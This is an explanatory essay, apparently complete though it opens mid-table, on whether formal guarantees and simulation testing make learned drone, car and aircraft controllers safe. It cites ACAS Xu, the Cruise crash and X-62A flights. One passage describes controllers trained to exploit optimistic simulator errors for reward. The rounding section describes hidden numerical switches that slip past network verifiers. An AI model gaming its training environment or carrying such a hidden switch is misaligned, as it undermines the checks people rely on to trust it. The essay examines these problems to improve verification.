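| Flight hours per year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
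| Crashes per million hours | 1,000 | 100 |
| Injuries per crash | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Injuries per million hours | 10 | 5 |
| Injuries per year | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Each hour of flight is now half as dangerous, but the drones injure someone every two years on average instead of every ten. The company can truthfully advertise the improvement per hour even though people in the town face more risk than before.

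The table leaves out injuries from whatever the drones replace. If vans would otherwise make all the extra deliveries and injure 1.8 people a year, total injuries fall from 1.9 a year to 0.5. If the extra flights mostly carry coffee that people would have made at home, there is no such saving. Expansion also doesn't depend on a proof, since Waymo has expanded greatly without one. The argument therefore shows that a regulator who looks only at the rate per hour can miss a rise in total harm, but not that guarantees are harmful overall. To keep total injuries constant while flight hours grow tenfold, the regulator would have to require injuries per hour to fall to a tenth.

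A company can also use a better guarantee to reduce its safety margins. Koopman and colleagues divide driving conditions partly so that cars can follow each other more closely. On a good road, their method allows a gap of about 40 metres at 25 m/s, where a single worst-case rule would require 727. The shorter gap makes the car practical to drive, but if the car mistakes ice for dry road, it may have 40 metres when it needs nearly 700. Most of the benefit of the proof then depends on recognising the road correctly, which the proof doesn't cover.

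### Armed drones and fighter aircraft

The mathematics of a reach-avoid guarantee is the same whatever the machine is used for. The target set can contain the states in which a drone has landed on a delivery pad, or those in which it is close enough to fire a missile. In the second case, the unsafe set might contain collisions with the ground and with friendly aircraft. A guarantee of 99% would then mean that the drone gets into firing position without such a collision at least 99 times in 100, but it would not take into account who is standing near the target.

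Designers can leave people out of a drone's model without meaning any harm. If no variable in the model's state describes where people are, the unsafe set is the same for an empty field and a crowded one. Someone has to decide to add people to the model, and the drone then needs sensors that can find them.

Critics add that armed forces hold back from using autonomous weapons partly because the weapons are unreliable, so methods that make learned controllers dependable will make such weapons more attractive. Armed forces are already interested in this kind of technology. Auto GCAS protects fighter pilots, and the US military has flown learned controllers in a modified fighter. It is less certain how much difference proofs would make, because armed forces may accept risks in war that an airline would not.

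One reply is that a more dependable weapon may kill fewer people by accident. The same methods could enforce restrictions. According to a response to Dickson's essay, advocates of provably safe systems have proposed hardware that provably works only within a set area or for a limited time. An armed drone's unsafe set could include hospitals and refugee camps. Such a drone would be an improvement over one without these limits if its navigation kept working under jamming and its operators kept the map current.

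But a map can't show whether a person in a permitted area is a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. A rule for telling them apart is even harder to specify than one for recognising a human being. The law of war also requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and there is no agreed formula for doing so.

The dual-use argument applies to many other improvements in aviation, including better engines and navigation, so it is a weak reason to stop research on proofs. It is a better reason to ask separately whether a machine works and whether anyone should use it, as some formal-methods researchers already do. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops shields for automated cars, but follows European guidelines in which technical robustness and safety is one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The others include human oversight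 and accountability, which a commander could neglect even if a drone satisfied its reach-avoid guarantee on every mission.

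## Whether a proof about a model holds for the real machine

Whether a real drone satisfies its guarantee on every mission depends on how closely it matches the model in the proof. This is the first point on which the four views disagree. Supporters of proofs and of runtime guards think engineers can list the assumptions that matter and check them, though a guard depends on fewer of them. Those who favour testing doubt that the list can ever be complete, and critics of guarantees expect people to forget the list even if it is complete.

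### What researchers assume

The survey by Li and colleagues is the broadest evidence on what researchers assume. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Of these papers, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance.

Li and colleagues copied out every guarantee from each paper, the conditions it depended on, and anything the paper reported about what happens if a condition fails. They looked for "assume" and phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to", and left out conditions too vague to be false, such as that the environment behaves reasonably. They then labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags. They merged and split the tags until new examples fitted without further changes, and coded a sample of 10–20% twice as a check. The shares below are of the 637 tags assigned, and the examples show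 what each kind of assumption could mean for the delivery drone.

| Subject of the assumption | Example for the delivery drone | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical form of the model | Each gust is independent of the last | 35.5% |
| Match between model and machine | The model predicts the next position to within 5 mm | 14.3% |
| Physics, motors and timing | The motors respond within 20 milliseconds | 12.7% |
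| Outside tools and data | The map of the building is correct | 10.0% |
| Sensing and perception | The position estimate is right to within 10 cm | 8.5% |
| Surroundings and other agents | Gusts stay below 8 metres per second | 7.1% |
| Starting states | The flight begins within 50 metres of the pad | 6.0% |
| Neural networks | Small changes in input cause small changes in output | 4.0% |
| Human behaviour and faults | Nobody jams the GPS signal | 1.9% |

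Half of the tags concern the model, either its form or its match with the machine. Conditions on sensing and perception are much rarer. Perception conditions are also less common for safety guarantees than for claims about feasibility or performance, even though a missed obstacle can invalidate a safety guarantee. Papers seldom state what their results require of a neural network, even when the system includes one, and usually treat it as just another smooth function.

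Li and colleagues cite a paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay as an example of how to state a sensing assumption. Its safety guarantee holds only if at most a fixed number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length. An engineer could check this on a real drone by counting lost measurements, but couldn't check an assumption of "reliable sensing" that way.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that some omissions may reflect page limits rather than carelessness, and that the broad tag for the model's form may have included some assumptions about sensors or networks. They also left out research on human interaction and security, which helps explain the small last row. More importantly, a survey of papers can't show how often the stated assumptions hold on real machines. It does show that someone checking whether a published guarantee applies to a particular drone would often lack the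 necessary figures for its sensors and network.

### How much error a certificate can absorb

For the match between model and machine, a short calculation gives the figure an engineer would need. The certificate of Žikelić and colleagues assigns each state $x$ a score $V(x)$, which must fall by at least some fixed amount $e$ on average at every step. Suppose the model predicts the next state $\hat{x}'$, but the real machine, given the same command and the same gust, moves to $x'$. Let $d$ be the largest possible distance between the two, and let $L$ be the most that the score can change per unit of distance. The real score after the step is then at most $Ld$ higher than the predicted one, so

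$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[V(\hat{x}')] + Ld \;\le\; V(x) - (e - Ld).$$

The guaranteed fall in the score shrinks from $e$ to $e - Ld$, where $d$ is the model error per step. With $e = 0.05$ and $L = 10$, an error of 0.002 leaves a fall of 0.03, and the proof still works, but its limit on the average flight time is longer. An error of 0.005 leaves no fall. The score still doesn't rise on average, so the drone still avoids the building with the stated probability, but the proof no longer shows that it ever lands. With any larger error, the proof establishes neither avoidance nor landing.

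These numbers are realistic for a certificate of this kind. Suppose the state is just the drone's position in metres, the required probability $p$ is 0.99, and the nearest permitted start is $D = 10$ metres from the building. The score must climb from at most 1 to at least 100 over those ten metres, so $L$ is at least 9.9. The average flight also takes at most $1/e$ steps, so if the modelled average is $N$ steps, $e$ is at most $1/N$. Together these limits give

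$$d \;<\; \frac{e}{L} \;\le\; \frac{D}{N}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For a flight of 20 one-second steps, the model has to predict the drone's position one second ahead to within about 5 millimetres. This allows a total error of about 10 centimetres over the whole flight, or 1% of the distance to the building. A stronger guarantee needs a more accurate model, so if the engineer wants 99.9% instead of 99%, the total allowed error falls to 1 centimetre.

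The calculation is cautious because it assumes every error pushes the drone in the worst direction at the place where the score is steepest. A certificate can be nearly flat far from the building, so an engineer who uses the local slope can accept larger errors there.

Engineers can allow for a known error by requiring the score to fall by $e + Ld$ in the model. But they have to know a value of $d$ that holds in every state the proof covers. Measurements from flights cover only some of those states, and if the model is a simulator, $d$ must also include the statistical error of its estimates. This supports those who favour testing, because $d$ has to come from experiments before a proof about the model can apply to the real machine. Those experiments should compare each predicted position with the real one, which gives 20 measurements of the model's error per flight, because a tester who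 only counts crashes learns little from a safe flight.

### Collision avoidance for uncrewed aircraft

A proof can also fail to protect a machine because it is about the wrong property. This happened with an early prototype of the neural networks that compress the advice table of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones. These networks didn't learn by trial and error, and they had no reach-avoid proof.

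*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the design. Once a second, the software takes in the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, and both speeds. It then gives one of five instructions: no turn, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system has 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, and chooses among them based on its previous instruction and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height.

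These networks became a popular test for verification tools, and most researchers checked properties of single outputs, such as that the system orders a turn whenever another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The aircraft may still collide even if this property holds in every case, because the property doesn't concern the closed loop.

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the closed loop was safe under favourable conditions, in which the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the drone followed every instruction exactly and immediately. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to try. They then worked backwards from every possible collision, defined as the aircraft being less than 500 feet apart at the same height, and calculated in one-second steps which states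 could have led to it. If the sequence of states reached back to one with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, they replayed it with the original networks, without rounding, to see whether the collision still happened.

They usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was flying at 114 feet per second (125 km/h) and another aircraft was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second (1,200 km/h). The drone was already moving clear of the other aircraft's path, and without the system the two would have missed each other. When they were about 54,500 feet apart, the system commanded a right turn, and it kept commanding right turns until the drone was back in the path. Just over a minute after the start of the run, the aircraft were 254 feet apart.

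Bak and Tran restored the guarantee by limiting the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved the rounded system safe in that range in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. The proof failed for speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and they found a real collision at 964. Few drones fly as fast as 1,000 feet per second (about 1,100 km/h), so the restored guarantee has little practical use.

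Even that proof depends on a simplification, because Bak and Tran checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can close by more than 2,000 feet between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

Because the networks were an early prototype, these collisions are not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu. They are more useful as evidence that verifying a network does not verify the whole aircraft, and that analysing the closed loop can find collisions that random testing misses. In 150 million random simulations with both aircraft at the same height, Bak and Tran found no collision in which the drone flew faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

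### Rounding errors on a real chip

A proof usually treats a network's numbers as exact, but the chip in the machine rounds the result of each operation, so the answer can depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ comes to 0, because the chip cannot store $2^{53} + 1$ and rounds it to $2^{53}$. If the chip does the subtraction first, the answer is 1.

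Differences like this can make a verified claim false. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained networks to classify small images and used a verifier to show that no slight change to an image would alter its label. They then darkened the image until the verifier could only just confirm this. From there, they found the altered version that came closest to getting a different label and added tiny random changes to it. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the networks, and in 82 of the 320 cases found an image that contradicted the verified claim.

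*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if whatever it proves is true of the exact mathematical network, and practically sound if whatever it proves is true of the network as it runs on real hardware. To show the difference, the researchers hid a small sum like the one above inside a network that reads handwritten digits, and used the result to switch the network's behaviour. One of their networks labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

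Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and all of them missed a switch of this kind. All also missed the hardest of three switches that respond to the order of operations. That switch never activated in the eight computing environments where the researchers ran the network, but a practically sound verifier would still have to allow for it.

Both teams worked with image classifiers and searched deliberately for failures, so their results don't show that rounding is likely to crash a drone. For an honestly built controller, the risk depends on the margin in the proof. Rounding is one more source of model error, and in 32-bit arithmetic the error from a single operation is less than one part in ten million. This is negligible next to an allowance of 5 millimetres, unless the network magnifies it greatly. But some margins are much thinner. The certificate that Mandal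 and colleagues found for a docking spacecraft has to fall by only one ten-millionth per step, which is slightly less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1. Such a proof needs a verifier that accounts for rounding.

A dishonest supplier is a greater danger, because they can hide a switch in the network that changes its output by any amount. A buyer who accepts a network because of a proof would have no protection against this.

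Verifying the network in exact arithmetic wouldn't solve the problem, because the chip running it would still round numbers. Szász and colleagues expect a practical fix to need strong assumptions about the computer. If the machine always uses the same number format, rounding rule and order of operations, a verifier can follow the same steps and account for each rounding. Many systems don't meet this condition, because they split the work among parallel processors and the order of operations can vary from run to run.

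Jia and Rinard suggest allowing only weights and signals that are multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough, rounding to the nearest permitted value removes the chip's arithmetic errors. Bak and Tran's method instead runs the network on every rounded input. This covers the real chip's arithmetic if the engineers run the network on the same hardware and software that the aircraft uses.

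These repairs tie a proof to a particular computer, so a new chip or software library would require a new check. Repeating the check should be practical for a controller with a few hundred neurons, whose operations can run in a fixed order on a single processor. It is much harder for the large networks that interpret camera images.

### A safe stop that did harm

The rounding problem has a known fix, at least for small networks. Mistakes about the surroundings are harder to fix, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, and had no reach-avoid proof. But the manoeuvre that did much of the harm has the same form as a reach-avoid task, because the car had to get to a safe stopping place without hitting anyone.

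Cruise (2024) filed the investigation report with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for the company, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. A woman was crossing the street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the driverless car in the next lane. The car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before its final stop.

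Exponent traced the second movement to a software error about where she was. The software used tracking data from just before the impact to determine which side of the car had been hit. The laser sensors detected only her raised leg at that moment, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not register the spot as a valid stopping place. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, and concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

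According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month because it could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was.

The car was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is too strong, since the term means only a stable stop that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash. He also advises readers to assume that both parts of the investigation report present Cruise as favourably as possible. The report's account of the dragging is more credible, however, because it damages the company.

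Suppose Cruise had proved that after any side collision, its car would reach the roadside without touching a person. The proof could have been correct for its model, and the car would still have dragged the pedestrian, because the model would have put her in the wrong place. The allowance for model error doesn't help here, because it covers a position that is wrong by a few centimetres, but not a person who is under the car when the software places them beside it.

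The crash is also a problem for designs that rely on a guard and a trusted backup, because pulling over is the kind of manoeuvre they would use as the backup. A backup is safe only in the situations it was designed for, so the software has to recognise the situation before it can choose the right backup. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. Engineers could write this rule into a specification and prove that the software follows it.

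The rule has a drawback, because a stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its car to move so soon because of public anger over robotaxis that had stopped in the street. He thinks a brief wait for a human assistant would have been justified. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then.

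### Checking assumptions in service

People on all sides of this disagreement could learn from a published list of each proof's assumptions, with numbers, and a log of every time one of them fails in service. Li and colleagues recommend such a list. They want researchers to specify the permitted starting states, limits on sensor noise and delay, and the lowest acceptable detection rate for objects that matter to safety, and to include a short analysis of how the guarantee weakens as these limits loosen.

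Software could do much of the logging. Fulton and Platzer use a tool called ModelPlex, which derives two kinds of monitor from the model used in a proof. A controller monitor checks whether the proof permits a command. A model monitor compares the state before and after each step and reports whether the model allows the change. If a gust pushes a drone further than the model allows, the model monitor reports it even if the drone lands safely.

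A model monitor warns only after the machine has departed from the model. A simpler check in the Cruise car illustrates the delay. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, so one wheel's rotation didn't match the others. The software detected the mismatch and stopped the car. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. But the check took effect almost six seconds after the impact, and the car needed another three seconds to stop. Monitors also can't directly detect something that the model leaves out, such as a person under the car.

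The record would show how much a proof is worth on the real machine. A failure can happen either while all the assumptions hold or after one of them has broken, so if the proof is correct,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{failure}) \;\le\; (1-p) + \mathbb{P}(\text{some assumption breaks}).$$

If a drone has a 99% safety guarantee and its assumptions break on 2% of flights, it fails on at most 3% of flights. Even with a proof of perfect safety, the operator could claim only that the drone is safe on at least 98% of flights. To show that the assumptions break on fewer than one flight in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 flights without a violation, by the same $3/n$ rule that applies to crashes. Those who favour testing are therefore right that a proof can't remove the need for operating experience.

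But the proof makes that experience more informative. Strong gusts and lost measurements are much more common than crashes, so a log of violated assumptions can reveal a weak one long before anyone is hurt. If violations were rare and almost all failures followed a recorded one, this would be strong evidence that proofs hold for real machines. If machines kept failing while every listed assumption appeared to hold, either the lists would be incomplete or the monitors would be missing violations, as those who favour testing expect.

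Someone other than the manufacturer would need access to the log. By the morning after the San Francisco crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, according to the report Cruise filed. That day, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of them, and the staff did not mention the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

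## How far verification in simulation can be trusted

Before machines enter service, there is no log of broken assumptions, and engineers must decide whether a learned controller is safe enough to use. Most of what they know about it comes from a simulator. Supporters of proofs, runtime guards and testing all rely on simulation to some extent, so they need to know how well simulated results predict the real machine's behavior.

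### Why engineers can't do without simulation

Reinforcement learning needs many failures to learn from. Shield AI (2025), a company that builds AI pilots for military aircraft, says its agents complete millions of simulated dogfights a day. A real aircraft would probably crash on the first day, and even if it didn't, it would need almost two years of continuous flying to complete a million one-minute dogfights. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) points out that data from real aircraft are also scarce, expensive and, in defence, often classified.

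Testers can put a dummy pedestrian in front of a car, but they can't aim two airliners at each other to see whether a collision warning comes in time. A simulator can run that test safely. It can also replay exactly the same gust, so engineers can check whether a repaired controller handles the conditions in which the old one failed.

### What a simulated failure rate supports

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and on the real machine. One way to measure it is to compare the probabilities of whole flights. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any set of trajectories $A$:

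$$d \;=\; \sup_A \big|\,\mathbb{P}_{\text{real}}(A) - \mathbb{P}_{\text{sim}}(A)\,\big|.$$

The trajectories that end in failure are one such set, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \;\le\; p_{\text{sim}} + d.$$

Suppose the delivery drone completes 10,000 simulated flights without a failure. The $3/n$ rule then gives an upper bound of 0.0003 on its simulated failure rate, at 95% confidence. If $d$ is 0.01, the upper bound on its real failure rate is 0.0103, about 34 times as high. A million simulated flights without a failure would lower that bound only to 0.010003.

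A better simulator would help much more. High-fidelity simulation takes a lot of computing, as Elimelech and colleagues note, so engineers must often choose between many crude runs and fewer accurate ones. In this example, 1,000 clean runs in a simulator with a $d$ of 0.001 would support a failure rate of 0.004, less than half the figure from 10,000 runs in the cruder simulator.

The bound is cautious because it counts the whole difference between simulation and reality as extra failures, even when the difference is harmless. If the real drone always drifts a millimetre further left than the simulated one, no real flight exactly matches a simulated flight, so $d$ is 1 and the bound gives no information.

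Engineers can avoid this problem by allowing a margin. They fly the real drone, record the wind, and simulate the same flight from the same starting point. The real drone can hit the building only if the simulated one comes within a distance $m$ of it, or if the two flights differ by more than $m$ at some moment. Therefore

$$p_{\text{crash}} \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\text{simulated flight comes within } m \text{ of the building}) \;+\; \mathbb{P}(\text{flights differ by more than } m).$$

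Suppose $m$ is 20 cm, none of 10,000 simulated flights comes that close, and none of 300 real flights differs from its simulated partner by more than 20 cm. The two terms are then at most 0.0003 and 0.01, each at 95% confidence, so the total is again at most 0.0103.

But 300 clean flights past the actual building would have supported a limit of 0.01 without any simulation, so the simulator has not improved the limit. It does let engineers make the 300 comparison flights in an open field, where a mistake does no harm, and apply the result to a building that nobody has flown near. They still have to show that the comparison holds near the building, because walls create turbulence that an open field doesn't have.

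To support a claim of a much lower failure rate, engineers need either many more real flights or a physical reason to think large deviations are impossible. For example, if the largest deviation in 300 drone flights was 2 cm, engineers would have to rely on the drone's physics, and not just the number of flights, to judge that a 20 cm margin is generous.

### When one simulator does three jobs

Companies can use the same simulator to train a controller, produce its guarantee, and supply the evidence for its approval. The three results will then agree even if the simulator is wrong.

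Suppose a drone flying at 10 m/s has to stop before a wall. In the simulator, it can brake at 5 m/s² and stop in 10 metres. The real drone can brake at only 4.5 m/s² and needs 11.1 metres. A cautious controller that starts braking 15 metres from the wall is safe in both cases. A controller trained to save time may learn to brake at 10.5 metres, which works in every simulated run, but the real drone would hit the wall at about 2.3 m/s.

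The same simulator error is harmless to one controller and makes the other crash every time. Training makes the harmful case more likely, because a controller can earn extra reward by relying on errors wherever the simulator is too optimistic, and training optimises for reward. A simulator that predicted the behaviour of last year's controller well may therefore predict this year's badly, and more simulated runs won't reveal the problem.

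This mechanism is the strongest reason to distrust a guarantee that comes entirely from simulation. Engineers can reduce the problem by verifying the controller in a second simulator built by different people. If the second one models the motors correctly, it will expose the late braking, but the two simulators may still share an error if both teams used the same wind tunnel data. Engineers can also vary the braking strength during training so that the controller can't rely on one value, though this protects only against errors in the quantities they thought to vary.

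### A guarantee drawn entirely from simulation

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) trains neural controllers for standard simulated robots, such as a humanoid that has to run without falling. The software starts with a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and all the disturbances during a run. It makes random changes to the network's weights, tries the altered networks on these scenarios, and moves the weights towards the versions that did better. It then tests the resulting controller on newly drawn scenarios. If the controller fails one, the software adds that scenario to the set and resumes the search.

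This resembles the learner and verifier of Žikelić and colleagues, except that the verifier here samples scenarios instead of covering every state. When it finds no more failures, Curcio and colleagues can state that, with confidence at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{scenario}}\big[\text{the controller violates the specification}\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Curcio and colleagues set both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 1%. For a single controller tested once, 459 clean runs would be enough, because $0.99^{459}$ is just under 0.01. Curcio and colleagues require well over 1,000. The stricter count makes sense because the software keeps proposing controllers until one passes, so there are more chances for a bad controller to pass by luck.

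The specification requires the robot not to fall, to earn at least a stated total reward, and in some tasks to stay within a speed limit. This isn't a reach-avoid guarantee because there is no target set, but the minimum reward still rules out a robot that stays safe by doing nothing.

The method's humanoid earns a verified minimum of 12,240, higher than the average of 11,888 reported for the best competing method. On a four-legged robot, its minimum was 6,505, below the best reported average of 10,133. Curcio and colleagues also applied their safety check to 25 publicly available controllers trained with standard methods, and 19 failed. Standard training evidently leaves many faults that a modest number of simulated runs can reveal.

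According to the paper's introduction, the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", but the theorem allows it to fall in up to 1% of scenarios.

To allow for differences between simulation and reality, Curcio and colleagues repeated the experiments with random noise of about 1% on the sensors and motors. The software still found controllers that passed, though the verified minimum fell by about 10% for the humanoid and by 27% for a two-legged walker. This check is useful but covers only one kind of error. Noise that changes at every step tends to cancel out over a run, but a motor that is always 10% too weak causes an error in the same direction every time, as in the braking example.

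The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Training the humanoid took almost 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 15 months on one. Competing methods needed between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics processor, but provided no guarantee.

The guarantee covers only scenarios drawn from the simulator. If $d$ were 0.01, the 1% limit would become 2% on a real robot. Nobody knows $d$ for these robots, and Curcio and colleagues leave transfer to hardware for future work.

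### Whether the simulated cases cover the real ones

A failure rate measured in simulation also depends on which situations the simulator presents. Suppose a controller fails in 0.1% of ordinary encounters and 10% of difficult ones. If difficult encounters make up 1% of the simulated encounters but 5% of the real ones, the controller will fail in about 0.2% of encounters in simulation and 0.6% in reality, even if the simulator's physics is perfect.

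The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore expects developers to show that their test data are complete, meaning they cover every part of the operational design domain, and representative, meaning they occur in the right proportions. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have tried to quantify both requirements. Their example is a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks with no reach-avoid proof to generate instructions for pilots to climb or descend.

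In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) divided each input into small ranges, such as 100 for the relative altitude and 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest. This gave 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced these to 192,000 by leaving out the system's previous instruction and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. They then removed combinations that they judged physically unable to lead to a collision. For instance, with 10 seconds left, an aircraft that can climb at 3,200 feet per minute can't close a gap of 1,000 feet.

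This left 76,416 combinations. The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but these covered only 2,001 combinations, or 2.62%. A large simulated dataset can therefore leave almost all of the relevant conditions untested. The low figure is not a criticism of the networks, because the earlier simulations were not designed for coverage. The method also lists the missing combinations, which testers can turn into new scenarios.

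Stefani and colleagues stress that coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient. A combination counts as covered once a single data point falls within it, even if the network gave terrible advice there.

Their claim that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination is less convincing. They removed encounters in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically, but these are safe only if the network doesn't reverse the aircraft's course. The early ACAS Xu prototype that Bak and Tran analysed made a similar mistake with turns. Leaving out the previous instruction is also risky, because in that prototype it helped determine which network gave the next one.

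For representativeness, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared data from the same series of experiments with the proportions that experts would expect. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D \;=\; \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ is the expected share of cases in range $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the share in the data. It is zero when the two match exactly. The data on relative altitude filled about 90% of the ranges, but $D$ was 1.04, more than twice the value that Stefani and colleagues count as a failure. Most of the simulated encounters had the aircraft within 500 feet of each other in altitude, while the experts expected them to be spread much more widely.

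The same altitude data scored "good" on a second measure, so the verdict depends partly on the choice of measure and partly on the experts. Stefani and colleagues had no records of real encounters for comparison, and they acknowledge that the assumed spread was probably too wide.

Even a good score can leave a large gap. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, relates this divergence to the distance in the earlier bound:

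$$d \;\le\; \sqrt{D/2}.$$

Stefani and colleagues rate any divergence below 0.05 as "excellent", but a divergence of 0.05 allows a distance of almost 0.16. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.01, $D$ would have to be no more than 0.0002. Their best-matched variable in this system, the time until closest approach, had a divergence of about 0.0002. Their thresholds are suggestions, not regulatory limits, and a regulator who wanted to rely on simulated failure rates would need much stricter ones.

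### From simulation to a fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots. Its learned controllers have no reach-avoid proof, but they provide some of the best evidence on how learned controllers transfer from a simulator to a full-sized aircraft.

Four teams first flew their software on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme. Its programme manager said in *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the flights met no major issues but did show "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The programme had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage, which saved a year or more. These first flights still used simulated opponents and weapons, so they tested only part of the system outside simulation.

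In September 2023 the aircraft flew against a crewed F-16. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and then flew the two aircraft nose to nose, within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph (DefenseScoop, 2024). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the team sometimes revised the flight control software within a day.

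Some of those changes presumably added abilities instead of correcting errors, so the total doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap. But the team kept changing safety-critical software after the aircraft had begun to fly, and each change weakened the evidence from earlier simulations and flights.

Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but a few dozen flights are too few to reliably reveal a fault that occurs once in a thousand flights.

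*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised earlier tests of the X-62A for leaving out real sensors and uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since dealt with part of this criticism. In April 2026, AI agents on the aircraft used data from a real infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). The failure rate can't be calculated from this count without the number of attempts.

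The Air Force has kept its safeguards, so the people who know these simulators best still don't rely on them alone. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the aircraft followed the AI's commands within limits set by its users. In other F-16s that AI agents began flying in 2026, a pilot stays in the cockpit and can return to human control with a switch (DARPA, 2026).

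A satellite can't carry a safety pilot, but its surroundings are much easier to simulate than those of an aircraft in a dogfight, because there is no air or traffic to model. In October 2025 a controller that a University of Würzburg team had trained in simulation turned a small satellite to a commanded orientation in orbit.

### From a proof to a pair of racing drones

The fighter flights tested controllers that had not been proved safe. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a reach-avoid guarantee on real drones. One small drone had to overtake another and fly through a gate with a radius of 30 cm, while staying out of the air pushed down by the other drone's propellers. The other drone's acceleration was not known exactly, but the proof assumed that the uncertain part was at most 0.1 m/s².

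The team trained a controller and a value function, then checked which starting states were really safe. For each state, software calculated the planned flight and a zone around it that contained every flight the disturbances could produce. If $\varepsilon_x$ is the uncertainty in the starting state and $\varepsilon_d$ the largest disturbance, the radius of the zone after $t$ steps is

$$\Delta_t \;=\; L_x^t\,\varepsilon_x \;+\; \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} L_x^k L_d\,\varepsilon_d,$$

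where $L_x$ and $L_d$ limit how strongly one step can magnify a difference in state or disturbance. The proof succeeds if the whole zone reaches the target without touching anything unsafe. If each step can magnify a difference by 10%, an initial uncertainty of 1 cm grows to about 4 cm over 15 steps, the length that the team used. A second method calculated a tighter zone at the cost of more computing.

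In simulation, the controller succeeded from 89% of the states that the value function alone marked as safe, and from 100% of those that passed the tighter check. The team then flew real drones from 50 verified starting states, and the first drone overtook the second every time.

This is good evidence that a proof about a simple model can hold for a real machine. The model treated each drone as a point that can accelerate in any direction, which worked because the drones flew gently, accelerating at no more than 1 m/s² along each axis. The same model would be a poor fit for the drone that beat the human racing champions.

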